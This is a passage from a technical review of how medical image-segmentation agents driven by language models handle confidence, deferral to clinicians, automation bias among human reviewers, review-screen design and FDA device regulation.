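Deferral works only if confidence tends to be higher for right answers than for wrong ones, which a low expected calibration error (ECE) does not guarantee. If a model is right 70% of the time and assigns 70% confidence to every answer, its ECE is 0, but no threshold can separate its right answers from its wrong ones. A model that assigns 99% to every right answer and 95% to every wrong one is badly overconfident when wrong, but a threshold of 97% separates the two perfectly.

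The area under the ROC curve (AUROC) measures this separation. It is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

*Just how sure are you?* (2026) found that two models answering medical questions had low expected calibration error (ECE) on one dataset because their confidence clustered near their overall accuracy, but their confidence values for right and wrong answers overlapped. Training the models to separate these values improved AUROC and slightly worsened ECE.

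Developers can correct overconfidence after training, but the usual corrections do not change which answers rank highest. *Rethinking Uncertainty in Segmentation* (Maganti, 2026) tested one such correction, temperature scaling, on masks of retinal blood vessels. Temperature scaling left the ranking of uncertain pixels unchanged and slightly raised expected calibration error (ECE), from 0.035 to 0.043 with Monte Carlo dropout.

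In *Overconfidence and Calibration in Medical VQA*, Byun, Park and colleagues (2026) found that neither larger models nor different prompts removed overconfidence in three model families. They recommend correcting confidence scores after training as standard practice. They also tested adding a signal that detects claims unsupported by the image. Unlike rescaling the scores alone, adding this signal can change which answers a system sends to a doctor.

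### Confident errors on brain MRI

Sabbaghziarani, Abavisani and Plis (2026), in *Confident but Unreliable*, audited the stated confidence of six small multimodal models. They used 4,102 images: 4,032 brain MRI slices from 250 people and 70 controls without a brain, which were photographs and synthetic noise. The multiple-choice questions covered the type of MRI image, the plane of the slice, whether the image showed a brain, whether a tumour was visible and which side it was on. The models also stated their confidence from 0 to 100, which the table shows on a 0-to-1 scale:

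| Model | Accuracy | ECE | Mean confidence when wrong | Confident errors, share of all answers | Appropriate abstention on controls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL2.5-8B | 0.567 | 0.361 | 0.917 | 42.6% | 58.9% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 0.514 | 0.361 | 0.844 | 35.7% | 36.8% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 0.563 | 0.272 | 0.819 | 36.0% | 62.9% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.531 | 0.404 | 0.922 | 46.2% | 73.9% |
| Gemma-4-12B | 0.670 | 0.307 | 0.968 | 33.0% | 75.0% |
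| MedGemma-4B | 0.571 | 0.381 | 0.949 | 42.8% | 50.4% |

A confident error is a wrong answer with a stated confidence of at least 80%. Gemma-4-12B was the most accurate model and also the most confident when wrong. About 33% of its answers were wrong, and nearly all of these were confident errors (33.0% of all answers). A hospital that sent only answers below 80% confidence to a doctor would have caught almost none of its errors, or those of InternVL2.5, Gemma-3 and MedGemma.

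Raising the threshold would probably not help much with Gemma-4-12B, because its mean confidence was 0.97 on wrong answers and at most about 0.98 on right ones. The second figure follows from the model's accuracy of 0.670 and ECE of 0.307. ECE is at least as large as the gap between mean confidence and accuracy, so the model's mean confidence across all answers can't have exceeded 0.670 + 0.307 = 0.977.

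Comparing Gemma-3 with MedGemma, its medical version, gives a rough test of medical adaptation. From Gemma-3 to MedGemma, balanced accuracy at detecting a tumour rose from 0.46 to 0.58, where guessing would score 0.50. Mean confidence on wrong answers also rose, from 0.92 to 0.95, while expected calibration error (ECE) fell only from 0.40 to 0.38. MedGemma abstained appropriately less often on the controls and more often misidentified them as brain MRI. The two models' image encoders were also trained differently, so the comparison does not isolate one cause.

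The audit used single slices and models with at most 12 billion parameters, and its 70 controls were too few to estimate precisely how often the models abstain. It also tested question answering, so its findings about confidence may not apply to an agent judging a mask.

A larger version of MedGemma had a similar problem on microscope images. *Diagnosing Verbalized Confidence in a Medical Vision-Language Model for Selective Prediction* (Sinhal, Sinhal and colleagues, 2026) tested how the 27-billion-parameter version classified 17,184 images of bowel tissue. The model gave the same confidence to 96% of the images in the main set. AUROC was 0.50 on that set and 0.53 on images from other patients, compared with about 0.70 for the general-purpose Gemma-3.

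The stability of MedGemma's answers was a better guide to which images to refer than its stated confidence. Sinhal and colleagues asked the model about each of 3,600 images using five versions of the prompt, then referred the images on which its answers agreed least. Accuracy on the remaining images, summarised over different referral rates, was 0.12 higher than with random referral on the main set and 0.11 higher on the other set.

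However, one restructured prompt made MedGemma's stated confidence about as useful as this agreement, so developers would need to retest the confidence signal after rewording a prompt. Answers can also be stable for the wrong reasons. Misleading text made wrong diagnoses more consistent in the dermatology experiments, and Sinhal and colleagues cite a medical model that answered consistently while barely using the image.

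### When confidence ends the loop

Liu and colleagues' MedSAM-3 Agent keeps refining a mask until it is "confident" that it has met the request. *SegBanana* (2026) describes a similar loop, which ends when the controlling model selects "Accept" or the system reaches its computing limit. In both designs, an uncalibrated judgement determines whether refinement continues.

Repeated inspection gives a model more chances to accept a wrong mask. Suppose a model accepts a third of wrong masks, close to the rate for Gemini 2.5 Flash in Sheng and colleagues' grading test. If a mask is still wrong in each of three rounds and the verdicts are independent, the model has a 1 − (2/3)³, or 70%, chance of accepting it at least once. The chance is lower if the model tends to repeat its earlier verdict, but the false-acceptance rate for one inspection can still understate the rate for the whole loop.

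Stated confidence may also affect whether a model answers. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) found that stated confidence helped to predict when four general-purpose models would abstain. Its expected calibration error was 0.16 to 0.27, compared with 0.03 to 0.11 for separately calibrated confidence. An agent that relies on stated confidence may therefore stop too early even when a better estimate is available.

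Using tools can add to overconfidence. *The Confidence Dichotomy* (2026) found that tools that retrieve noisy evidence, such as web search, systematically made agents overconfident, though it is unclear whether a segmentation tool has the same effect. In *Agentic Confidence Calibration*, Zhang, Xiong and Wu (2026) argue that methods for calibrating a single answer do not handle errors that build up over several steps, and they instead estimate confidence from signals recorded throughout an agent's run. For a refinement agent, these signals could include whether the mask kept changing or the tool's score suddenly fell.

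### The trade-off in deferral

Deferral reduces errors among the accepted cases but leaves more work for doctors. Coverage is the share of cases that the system accepts without review. Suppose 200 of 1,000 masks are wrong, and the system accepts those with the highest confidence:

| Coverage | Masks for review | Wrong masks accepted | Error rate among accepted masks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 | 200 | 20% |
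| 80% | 200 | 96 | 12% |
| 50% | 500 | 25 | 5% |
| 20% | 800 | 4 | 2% |

If confidence carried no information, the error rate among accepted masks would stay at 20% however many the doctors reviewed.

*RetinaGuard* (Sulman, Saeed and colleagues, 2026) provides real figures for eye disease, although it classifies retinal photographs rather than segmenting them. It combines a diagnostic model's uncertainty with image quality, a second model's answer and other evidence to predict which decisions are unsafe. A decision counts as unsafe if it gets the screening result wrong or misses a disease.

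The weaker of the two diagnostic models made unsafe decisions on 280 of 640 images. When RetinaGuard referred 20% of the images, it caught 119 of these decisions, compared with 88 when the least confident cases were referred instead. But 161 of the 512 accepted images (31%) still had unsafe decisions. With the stronger diagnostic model, RetinaGuard added nothing beyond that model's own uncertainty.

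A stated error limit can apply to all patients or only to the cases a system accepts. RetinaGuard's limit applies to unsafe acceptances as a share of all patients. With the weaker model and a nominal limit of 5%, it accepted 37.0% of cases. If the limit were just met, 5 of every 37 accepted decisions, or about 14%, would be unsafe. A hospital should check which rate a supplier means.

A system can also defer on individual pixels, which Maganti tested on 20 retinal photographs. Deferring the most uncertain quarter of each image, as measured by test-time augmentation, lowered the error rate on the accepted pixels from 6.4% to 1.3%. Deferring a third of the pixels, using Monte Carlo dropout and one fixed threshold for all images, lowered it only from 6.6% to 4.8%.

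Retinal vessels suit this method because many errors lie along their edges, where uncertainty is high. The result may not apply to a tumour the tool has missed entirely. Deferred pixels may be scattered across the image, so reviewing a quarter of the pixels could take much more than a quarter of the usual time.

### Setting a threshold at each hospital

Conformal risk control is a method for choosing a threshold with a statistical guarantee. A hospital could use it to limit how many patients receive a wrong mask without review:

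1. Fix the versions of the language model, prompt, segmentation tool and confidence signal.
2. Run the complete agent on *n* local cases that developers did not use to train or adjust it. Have experts label each final mask as acceptable or wrong.
3. Choose a limit, α, for wrong acceptances as a share of all patients.
4. Lower the confidence threshold, accepting more cases, for as long as (wrong masks accepted + 1) ÷ (*n* + 1) ≤ α.
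5. Check the threshold on separate local cases.

With 200 cases and a 5% limit, the threshold can let through at most nine wrong masks, because (9 + 1) ÷ 201 is just under 0.05. With 30 cases, it cannot let any through. With fewer than 19, the rule does not allow any mask to be accepted automatically.

The guarantee holds on average, over repeated choices of calibration cases and new patients, so a particular patient's mask may still be wrong. It also requires new cases to be statistically similar to the calibration cases. A new scanner, a different mix of patients or an update to the language model could break this condition.

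Adhikary, Chabi and Mastmeyer (2026), in *Bound-Aware Per-Organ Recall Risk Control for Multi-Organ CT Segmentation*, show how a threshold can fail at another site. They used a related guarantee to set thresholds for how readily nnU-Net marked each of 12 organs, so that it would miss no more than 10% of an organ's voxels on average. When they applied the same thresholds to a second collection of CT scans, seven organs exceeded the limit. For the duodenum, the share of voxels missed rose from 6% to 30%.

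Recalibrating with 25 local cases restored the limit for the liver, spleen, stomach, bladder and both kidneys. The other six organs had no useful threshold at that sample size, because thresholds that missed few voxels also marked too much surrounding tissue. Adhikary and colleagues suggest testing a workflow that sends those six organs for manual review.

Segmentations can still fail severely for some patients when the average error is within the limit. With conformal risk control and 25 local cases, the average met the limit, but for one organ, the segmentation missed more than 10% of the voxels in 17.4% of patients. A stricter method, which controls the average with high probability, reduced the highest such percentage to 1.0%, but it needs more cases to set a useful threshold.

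Once a threshold is in use, the hospital also needs to review a random sample of accepted cases, because reviewing only the deferred cases would not show how many wrong masks the system had accepted.

### Passing uncertainty to a reviewer or an agent

Several methods direct a reviewer to the part of a mask that may be wrong. For radiotherapy after prostate surgery, Buchner and colleagues describe 95% confidence bands around the target volume that show physicians where the outline is least certain. *DeferredSeg* (2026) assigns ambiguous pixels to human experts and leaves the rest to the segmentation model.

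Other methods add a guarantee. *Controlling False Positives in Image Segmentation via Conformal Prediction* (Mossina and Friedrich, 2025) shrinks masks of bowel polyps until the share of wrongly included pixels is likely to stay below a chosen limit. *Quantifying Volumetric Risk* (2026) gives upper and lower limits for the volume of a tumour region or organ, which would be useful when a treatment decision depends on growth.

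Paul and colleagues use conformal risk control to decide which pixels to flag for a reviewer, aiming to leave no more than 20% of the wrong pixels unflagged on average. A single threshold for the whole image met this target but left 32% of the wrong pixels away from the outline unflagged in skin photographs and 36% in breast ultrasound. Most wrong pixels lie near the outline, so the lower miss rate there kept the overall average within the target.

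Setting separate thresholds for the outline and the rest of the image reduced those figures to 19% and 21%. The flagged area grew from 9.8% to 11.4% of the average skin photograph and from 15.1% to 20.0% of the average ultrasound image. In the worst 5% of ultrasound images, the reviewer would have to inspect more than 38% of the image.

The separate thresholds also failed on skin photographs from another source, where they did not flag 26% of the errors away from the outline. Recalibrating them with 100 of those images brought the average back to 19%. Recalibration could not help when the error-predicting network gave a missed lesion a low risk, because no reasonable threshold would flag it. Paul and colleagues did not test whether reviewers worked faster or corrected more errors.

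Software can also use uncertainty to improve a mask. *BALD-SAM* uses uncertainty to choose the next prompt for SAM, and *Towards Integrating Uncertainty for Domain-Agnostic Segmentation* (2025) feeds an uncertainty map back into SAM, with small gains in some tests. Neither method relies on a language model to inspect the mask. *ConfAgents* (2025) uses conformal prediction to guide a group of language-model agents, but for diagnosis rather than segmentation.

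None of these experiments tests whether a guarantee holds when a language model repeatedly corrects a medical mask. Buchner and colleagues call uncertainty a "logical next step" for language-guided contouring, and *Quantifying Volumetric Risk* says the use of calibrated uncertainty in medical language-model systems is still limited.

A threshold calibrated for a single-pass tool would not keep its guarantee when applied to a refinement agent. The agent changes the masks, and if it keeps trying until a score passes the threshold, it may select masks with inflated scores. Developers would need to calibrate the threshold on the final masks from the complete loop. Sulman and colleagues follow this principle in RetinaGuard by fixing the rules for calling extra tools before they set the acceptance threshold.

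## What human reviewers can and cannot catch

Safety depends on how many errors the reviewing clinician notices, whether they review every mask or only the cases an agent defers. In the joint statement *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology*, five radiology societies note that recent studies cast doubt on whether people and AI tools catch each other's errors.

The main concern is automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's suggestion even when it is wrong. A reviewer may accept a lesion that isn't there or overlook one that the software missed. According to the review *Augmentation or erosion?*, researchers first described the effect in aviation.

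### Reader studies

Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, had 27 radiologists rate mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of suspicion for breast cancer. The radiologists saw a suggested rating for each mammogram and believed that it came from an AI system. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, which gave them reason to trust the system. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong. The radiologists rated these shares of the mammograms correctly:

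| Experience | Suggestion correct | Suggestion wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience reduced the effect but did not remove it. However, as the trade magazine Diagnostic Imaging reported, the experiment had no unaided readings for comparison, so some of the drop could have come from mammograms that were harder to read.

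In *Automation bias in action*, Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026) tested 10 readers from the NHS breast screening programme, who had a median of 14 years' experience. The readers assessed 60 cases unaided, then again six weeks later with a commercial AI tool. On the 14 cancers that the tool missed, their median sensitivity fell from 71% to 39%, or from about ten cancers found to five or six.

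The tool's false alarms did less harm. On 14 cancer-free cases that it wrongly marked, the readers' specificity rose from 21% without AI to 39% with it. The tool gave each mark a suspicion score, and a low score may have reassured the readers. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, a news report on the study, shows a normal mammogram with three marks, none scoring above 35 out of 100. Six of the ten readers flagged something on it without AI, but only two did with AI.

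AI assistance can also improve performance. The Radiological Society of North America's *AI Helps Radiologists Spot More Lesions in Mammograms* (2025) describes a test in which 12 radiologists read mammograms from 150 women, half of whom had breast cancer. The radiologists were more accurate overall with AI, although their average sensitivity, specificity and reading time did not clearly change. Eye tracking showed that they spent more time on areas containing lesions and, according to AuntMinnie's *AI helps radiologists focus on lesions more than entire breast on mammo*, less time on the rest of the breast. This shift helps when the AI marks the cancer but could do harm when the AI misses it.

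Screening programmes provide evidence on a much larger scale. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening*, a review, gives these results for three of them:

| Programme | Cancers found per 1,000 screens, without AI | With AI | Other results with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRAIM, Germany | 5.7 | 6.7 | About the same share of women recalled |
| MASAI trial, Sweden | 5.1 | 6.1 | Same false-positive rate, 44% less reading work |
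| National programme, Denmark | 7.0 | 8.2 | Fewer false positives, 34% less reading work |

These gains are compatible with strong automation bias. Suppose a tool misses 10% of cancers and readers' sensitivity on those cancers falls by 32 percentage points, as it did in Taib and colleagues' experiment. That alone lowers overall sensitivity by 3.2 points. If the tool's marks raise sensitivity on the other 90% of cancers by about 3.6 points, overall sensitivity is unchanged. Any larger gain benefits patients on average, but those whose cancers the tool misses are still worse off than they would have been with unaided readers.

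People also don't always trust software more than they trust colleagues. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, when second readers received a wrong first opinion, the odds of a correct final decision were about twice as high if that opinion came from AI rather than a person. Final accuracy was still lower with AI as the first reader (80.8%, compared with 85.0% with a person) because the AI gave more false alarms.

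The effect of experience varies between tasks. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers checked 20 brain scans for aneurysms (bulges in blood vessels). On scans with false AI marks, the share rated as unremarkable fell from 63% to 23% among inexperienced readers but stayed at 63% among very experienced readers. Each percentage is based on only 30 ratings.

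Forming an opinion before seeing the AI's advice only partly protects reviewers from being misled by it. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts estimated the share of tumour cells in tissue images and then received AI advice. In 67 of 560 assessments, they followed advice that moved their estimate across a 25% threshold. They corrected a mistake in 29 of these cases and abandoned a right answer in 38. Time pressure did not make such reversals more common, but it made the resulting estimates less accurate.

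### What remains after a contour is corrected

These studies mostly concern findings and ratings. Radiotherapy provides closer evidence on masks, because clinicians there routinely correct automatic contours.

Correcting a contour is much faster than drawing one. In *Comprehensive and Clinically Accurate Head and Neck Organs at Risk Delineation* (2021), editing 42 automatic organ contours took an average of 10.5 minutes per patient, compared with 106.4 minutes for drawing them. For rectal cancer, *First implementation of full-workflow automation in radiotherapy* (2022) reports that an oncologist needed 3 to 8 minutes to correct a target contour and more than 30 to draw one. *BAT-RM* (2026), from the developers of a system for cervical cancer, reports time savings of 76% to 81% for three groups of readers.

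A small number of edits does not by itself prove that the contours were right. In *BAT-RM*, junior readers edited an average of 1.7 slices per case, seniors 0.9 and experts 0.4. The experts may have recognised that the slices they left unedited were acceptable, or they may have let errors pass.

Guberina, Khouya and colleagues (2026), in *Do AI-based contouring algorithms influence physicians in the online adaptive radiotherapy*, measured the error that remained after correction. During treatment for bladder cancer, software can transfer the clinical target volume from one scan to a later one, and a physician then adjusts it. The experiment had three steps:

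1. The researchers chose 13 parts of the target's surface where outlines from two algorithms differed by more than 5 mm. Nearby landmarks, such as bone, allowed them to establish the correct position.
2. Thirteen physicians corrected the outlines without knowing which algorithm had produced them.
3. The researchers measured the average distance between each corrected surface and the correct position.

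In 151 of 169 comparisons (89%), the outline that started with the larger error still had the larger error after correction. On average, the relationship was:

error after review ≈ 0.70 × error before review

A 10 mm error would therefore shrink to about 7 mm. The multiplier was 0.43 for the most effective physician and 1.03 for the least effective, who on average removed none of the error. Physicians with at least two years of contouring experience removed somewhat more of the error than those with less.

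The physicians had noticed many of the errors. They changed the worse outline more than the better one in 119 of the 169 comparisons, but they tended to stop correcting too soon. Psychologists call this anchoring, the tendency of a final judgement to stay close to its starting point.

Adding reviewers may not help much if they all edit the same contour. When Guberina and colleagues combined the physicians' corrected outlines into a consensus, about 62% of the original error remained, which was not significantly better than the average for individual physicians. The physicians had all started from the same faulty contour, so their corrected outlines shared some of its errors.

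The remaining errors affected the calculated dose. With a 3 mm safety margin, 38% of the small regions the worse algorithm left out received less than 95% of the intended effective dose. After correction, the figure was 23%. It fell to 8% only when the researchers widened the margin to 7 mm, which exposes more healthy tissue.

The experiment took place at one hospital and deliberately focused on places where the algorithms disagreed. The algorithms aligned scans and did not use a language model. The clinical target volume has no visible edge, so reviewers might correct the outline of a clearly visible organ more fully.

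A comparison with hand-drawn contours supports that distinction. Arjmandi, Sebzari and colleagues (2025), in *Clinical validation of AI‐assisted contouring in prostate radiation therapy treatment planning*, asked two experienced oncologists to draw contours by hand and, two months later, to correct contours from a commercial AI tool. A panel of three experts drew the reference. These are the Dice scores for the clinical target volume:

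| Comparison | Drawn by hand | AI contour after correction |
|---|---|---|
| First oncologist with reference | 0.85 | 0.81 |
| Second oncologist with reference | 0.83 | 0.80 |
| The two oncologists with each other | 0.78 | 0.89 |

The uncorrected AI contours scored 0.74. Corrections improved them, but they remained less accurate than the contours the oncologists drew themselves. When the oncologists started from the same AI contour, they agreed more with each other, but their contours were further from the reference. A hospital that measured only agreement between its doctors would have concluded that the tool improved contouring. For the bladder and the heads of the thigh bones, which have clearer edges, corrected AI contours were about as accurate as hand-drawn ones or slightly more so.

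The experiment also shows how much experts vary without software. When the oncologists drew the same prostate target twice, at least two weeks apart, the two versions had Dice scores of 0.86 and 0.83 with each other. A reviewer cannot reliably detect an error smaller than the normal variation in their own work.

Arjmandi and colleagues point out that the oncologists may have consciously decided that the AI contours were good enough. If they deliberately accepted less precision to save time, they need a clear standard of what is acceptable. Training might help if they were instead relying on the software without realizing it.

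### Errors that reviewers don't look for

In *Can physics review catch prescription and PTV margin errors* (2026), Court, Douglas and colleagues planted errors in automated prostate radiotherapy plans. Five medical physicists reviewed 20 plans, five of which had a wrong prescription, a wrong safety margin around the target, or both. The reviewers were supposed to do their usual checks and did not know the experiment was about these errors.

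The five physicists detected 80% of the wrong prescriptions and raised no false alarms about correct ones. Margin errors were much harder for them to catch. Two physicists never commented on margins and missed all four errors. The other three found all four, but they also flagged 6, 11 and 14 of the 16 plans with correct margins.

In half of the plans, the name of the target structure included "StandardMargin" or "NonStandardMargin", but the physicists did no better with these labels. They apparently did not expect to find such information in a name. Adding a second outline with a known margin did not help either.

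The error also did not show in the dose figures, because the software measured dose on the wrong target, where the faulty plans met their dose objectives. On the correct target, the median dose reaching at least 98% of the prostate volume was 56.2 Gy, below the required 57 Gy.

### Why refined masks are harder to review

A reviewer has to find the errors in a mask before correcting them. *Report on AI-Infused Contouring Workflows for Adaptive Proton Therapy* (2022) describes finding and editing errors as tightly coupled parts of the same task. Someone drawing a contour has to decide where every part of the boundary belongs, while someone correcting one makes decisions only about the parts that look wrong.

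Refinement can remove the visible flaws that would prompt a reviewer to look more closely. An agent may smooth ragged edges, fill holes and delete stray specks while leaving the mask on the wrong structure. The remaining errors may therefore be harder to notice than those in a first draft, even if there are fewer of them.

The final mask also doesn't show which alternatives the agent rejected. In the lung PET/CT case from MedFlowBench, the agent discarded a nearly correct mask and submitted one far from the tumour. A reviewer who saw both masks would have had an obvious reason to investigate, but with only the submitted mask, they would have had to find the tumour unaided.

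A fluent explanation could make a wrong mask more persuasive, but the evidence is indirect. *Augmentation or erosion?* calls the concern plausible but found no study that had tested it directly. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, residents received a numerical estimate of cancer risk together with a written interpretation, so the effect of the wording is hard to separate from the effect of the advice. A suitable experiment would show different reviewers the same wrong mask with no text, with a plain label or with a fluent rationale.

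Results from another group of residents suggest how an explanation might mislead. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, residents gave their reasons for changing their assessments after seeing AI output. When they changed only their confidence and not their rating, the main reason was that they trusted the AI more than their own first judgement, so their confidence could rise without new evidence from the image.

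### Where to place the human

A clinician can approve each refinement round, review the final mask or audit a sample of finished cases. The times reported for rectal cancer give a rough idea of the cost. Assume that correcting a final mask takes 3 to 8 minutes, that drawing a new one takes 30, and that each patient has two intermediate masks, which take a minute each to approve. For 1,000 patients, the options compare as follows:

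| Human task | Errors it is best placed to catch | Main weakness | Clinician time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve each round, then correct the final mask | Wrong target, harmful correction, rejection of a good mask | Slow, with repeated exposure to the agent's suggestions | 83 to 167 hours |
| Correct the final mask only | Errors visible in the finished outline | Corrections may stop too soon | 50 to 133 hours |
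| Audit 50 random cases by drawing new masks | Recurring faults and the overall error rate | Does not protect patients outside the sample | At least 25 hours |

Approving each round lets a clinician stop an error before later corrections build on it. MISeg-Agent works this way, and IR-SIS lets a clinician intervene in any round. The table leaves out the time clinicians would spend waiting for the agent, which could be considerable. An agent that takes dozens of steps would also produce more requests for approval than anyone could consider carefully.

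A clinician might get much of the benefit with less effort by confirming that the first prompt is on the right structure, then letting the agent outline it. In the *MedSAM-Agent* experiment on lung nodules, one correct click produced much better masks than the agent did on its own. The clinician would still need to review the final mask, because a later correction could move the mask elsewhere.

Final review fits most easily into existing work, and it can catch a mask that is clearly on the wrong organ. The contouring experiments give less reason to expect reviewers to correct subtle errors in a tumour target. If a measurement or plan depends on a few millimetres, the reviewer may need to draw the critical part of the boundary before seeing the agent's version.

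An audit needs independently drawn masks, because an auditor who edits the agent's masks would probably leave part of each error in place and underestimate the error rate. A small audit can also easily miss rare failures. If auditors find no serious errors in 50 cases, the true rate could still plausibly be as high as 6%.

Audits can also test the reviewers. A hospital could plant known errors in a set of test cases, as Court and colleagues did, and record how many the reviewers catch and how often they reject good masks. Without such a test, a low correction rate could mean either that the agent is accurate or that the reviewers are no longer checking carefully.

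### What the reviewer needs to see

Reviewers need enough information to question a mask, but a complete log of the agent's work could overwhelm them. In Taib and colleagues' study, the median reading time rose from 25 seconds with no AI marks to 34 seconds with four or more. *Agentic artificial intelligence in radiology workflow* (Yi, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "compound opacity" for the difficulty of tracing a decision through layers of interacting agents.

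A review screen could present the evidence in this order:

1. *The original scan, without an overlay.* The reviewer marks the target's location or records that it is absent before seeing the agent's answer.
2. *The final mask.* The reviewer can switch it on and off and look at the slices beyond its upper and lower ends, where missed tissue has no outline to draw attention to it.
3. *Intermediate masks that differ materially.* These include any mask in a different place and any that would change the measurement or treatment.
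4. *The tool calls behind the result.* A short list gives the scans, the phrase or click, and any alignment or measurement. This could reveal that the agent measured the wrong slice or entered a guess as a diameter.
5. *Unresolved disagreements.* The screen shows where two tools, or a tool and the language model, reached different results, even if the agent later settled on one.

Reviewers could read the agent's written rationale last, so that they examine the scan before seeing an argument for the mask. The full log would remain available for investigations. *Agentic AI and Large Language Models in Radiology* (Salehi, Singh and colleagues, 2025) describes proposals for mandatory audit trails that record each agent's contribution, confidence and reasons.

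Confidence displays need testing with reviewers as well as with benchmark data. Dratsch suggested to RSNA that showing the probability of each output could reduce automation bias, as could teaching users how the system reaches its outputs and making them feel accountable for their decisions. But if the software misses a lesion entirely, there may be no output to attach a probability to.

Uncertainty maps can also draw attention away from errors. In *Impact of deep learning model uncertainty on manual corrections to auto-segmentation* (Rogowski, Svalkvist and colleagues, 2025), four oncologists corrected prostate and rectum contours for 35 patients, first without a map of the model's uncertainty and then, at least four weeks later, with one. Three worked 14% to 33% faster with the map. In the areas of lowest uncertainty, the oncologists edited half as many voxels as they had without it.

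The saving is useful if those areas were correct, but the experiment had no independent reference to show whether the oncologists skipped unnecessary edits or missed real errors. Their feedback included a concern that inexperienced colleagues might hesitate to edit outside the coloured regions. The map would also direct the reviewer to the wrong part of the scan when the tool assigns high confidence to an error.

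General warnings are unlikely to be enough. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* describes chest X-ray research in which clinicians followed wrong AI advice even after being told the system was unreliable. Court and colleagues' reviewers instead proposed safe default settings, alerts when someone changes a setting, checklists and automatic verification. For a segmentation agent, an alert could appear when the final mask lies outside the region the clinician marked on the original scan. Software can check this for every patient, and the clinician's mark does not depend on the agent's mask.

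## What regulators and hospitals would have to require

Planted errors, blind first readings and independent audits take staff time, so suppliers and hospitals may skip them unless required to do them. Regulators can require some safeguards through device law, but Yi and colleagues point out that the existing framework was not designed for generative software that keeps changing.

### When segmentation software is a medical device

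In the United States, software is a medical device if its manufacturer intends it for diagnosing or treating disease, unless Congress has excluded that type of software. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 excluded some software that supports clinicians' decisions. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), from the US Food and Drug Administration, explains the four criteria that such software must meet:

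1. It does not acquire, process or analyse a medical image, or certain other signals and patterns.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as a patient's record or a treatment guideline.
3. It supports a health professional's decisions or gives them recommendations.
4. It lets the professional review the basis for each recommendation, so that they don't rely primarily on the software.

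A segmentation agent fails the first criterion because it analyzes medical images. FDA's examples of image analysis include making measurements, identifying abnormal structures and determining the size, shape or location of a suspected nodule. The rule covers skin photographs and pathology slides as well as CT, MRI and ultrasound.

A doctor's review does not exempt the software from regulation. FDA's examples of devices include a program that uses CT or MRI scans to create a radiotherapy plan for a clinician to review.

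An agent may combine regulated and unregulated functions. Software that suggests follow-up options based on a radiologist's report of low bone density can fall outside the definition of a medical device. If the software measured bone density from the scan, that function would be a device. The FDA assesses the device functions of these products under a separate policy, so adding a report-writing assistant would not exempt the segmentation step.

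The FDA issued the current guidance on 29 January 2026, replacing a version from earlier that month. The current version is final but not legally binding. In *LLMs in radiology may find opening in updated FDA guidance*, Bill Lotter of the Dana-Farber Cancer Institute told Carey that he expected little effect on traditional radiology AI, because software that analyses images directly still counts as a device.

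According to Buchner and colleagues, the FDA cleared Elekta's atlas-based contouring software, ABAS, in 2008 and Mirada's DLCExpert, the first commercial deep-learning tool for radiotherapy contours, in 2018. Both went through the 510(k) process, in which a manufacturer shows that a device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. New types of device with low or moderate risk can use the De Novo route, while the highest-risk devices need premarket approval.

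### Why an agent is harder to assess

The manufacturer of a fixed segmentation network can specify its inputs and outputs. For example, a test set can cover every structure on TotalSegmentator's list. The weights stay the same until the manufacturer releases a new version.

An agent that accepts free text has no such list. A user might ask for "the liver", "the lesion that grew" or "anything suspicious near the spine", and good results on the first request are weak evidence of how the agent will perform on the other two. Even two reasonable words for the same target can give very different masks, as "nuclei" and "cell" did with SAM 3.

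An agent that chooses among four actions in each of five rounds can also follow 4⁵, or 1,024, possible sequences, before counting different phrases or click positions. Because it may take a different path when it repeats the same case, a convincing test would run it several times on each scan. Each run would need to include the complete loop, since testing the language model and the segmentation tool separately would miss errors in how they work together.

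The manufacturer may not control the language model either. If it rents access to a general-purpose model over the internet, the supplier could update or withdraw that model for reasons unrelated to medicine. A different language model can greatly change the agent's accuracy, as it did with SAM 3 Agent, but the product name and screen the hospital sees could stay the same.

### Planned changes in the United States

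A manufacturer generally must file a new submission with FDA before making a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness, or a major change to its intended use. It can avoid repeated submissions by having FDA review a predetermined change control plan in advance. Congress added these plans to device law in December 2022.

FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) gives the current advice for AI devices. FDA first issued it as final guidance in December 2024, and the current version dates from August 2025. In FDA's *Final Guidance* (2025), a webinar for manufacturers, agency staff emphasised that plans are optional. A plan has three parts:

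- The *description of modifications* lists each planned change and the performance expected after it.
- The *modification protocol* sets out how the manufacturer will develop, test and introduce the change, including the results it must achieve.
- The *impact assessment* weighs the benefits and risks of the changes, separately and together.

FDA recommends that a manufacturer's plan for future changes include only a limited number of specific changes that the manufacturer can verify and validate. The plan should state whether software makes the changes automatically, whether every hospital gets the same version and how often updates will occur. A change needs no new submission if it matches the plan's description and the manufacturer follows the protocol, but it probably needs one if the manufacturer departs from the protocol.

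FDA's general rules would probably apply to a refinement agent as follows. The examples are hypothetical:

| Change | Probable treatment |
|---|---|
| Retrain the segmentation tool on more CT scans and pass the planned tests | No new submission |
| Retrain the tool but fail the planned test on small organs | The plan does not permit release |
| Adopt a later language model after testing the complete agent | Depends on how specifically the plan describes the change |
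| Continue using a language model that its supplier has changed without notice | Outside the plan; a significant change probably needs a new submission |
| Extend the agent from healthy organs to tumours | Probably a new submission, because the intended use changes |

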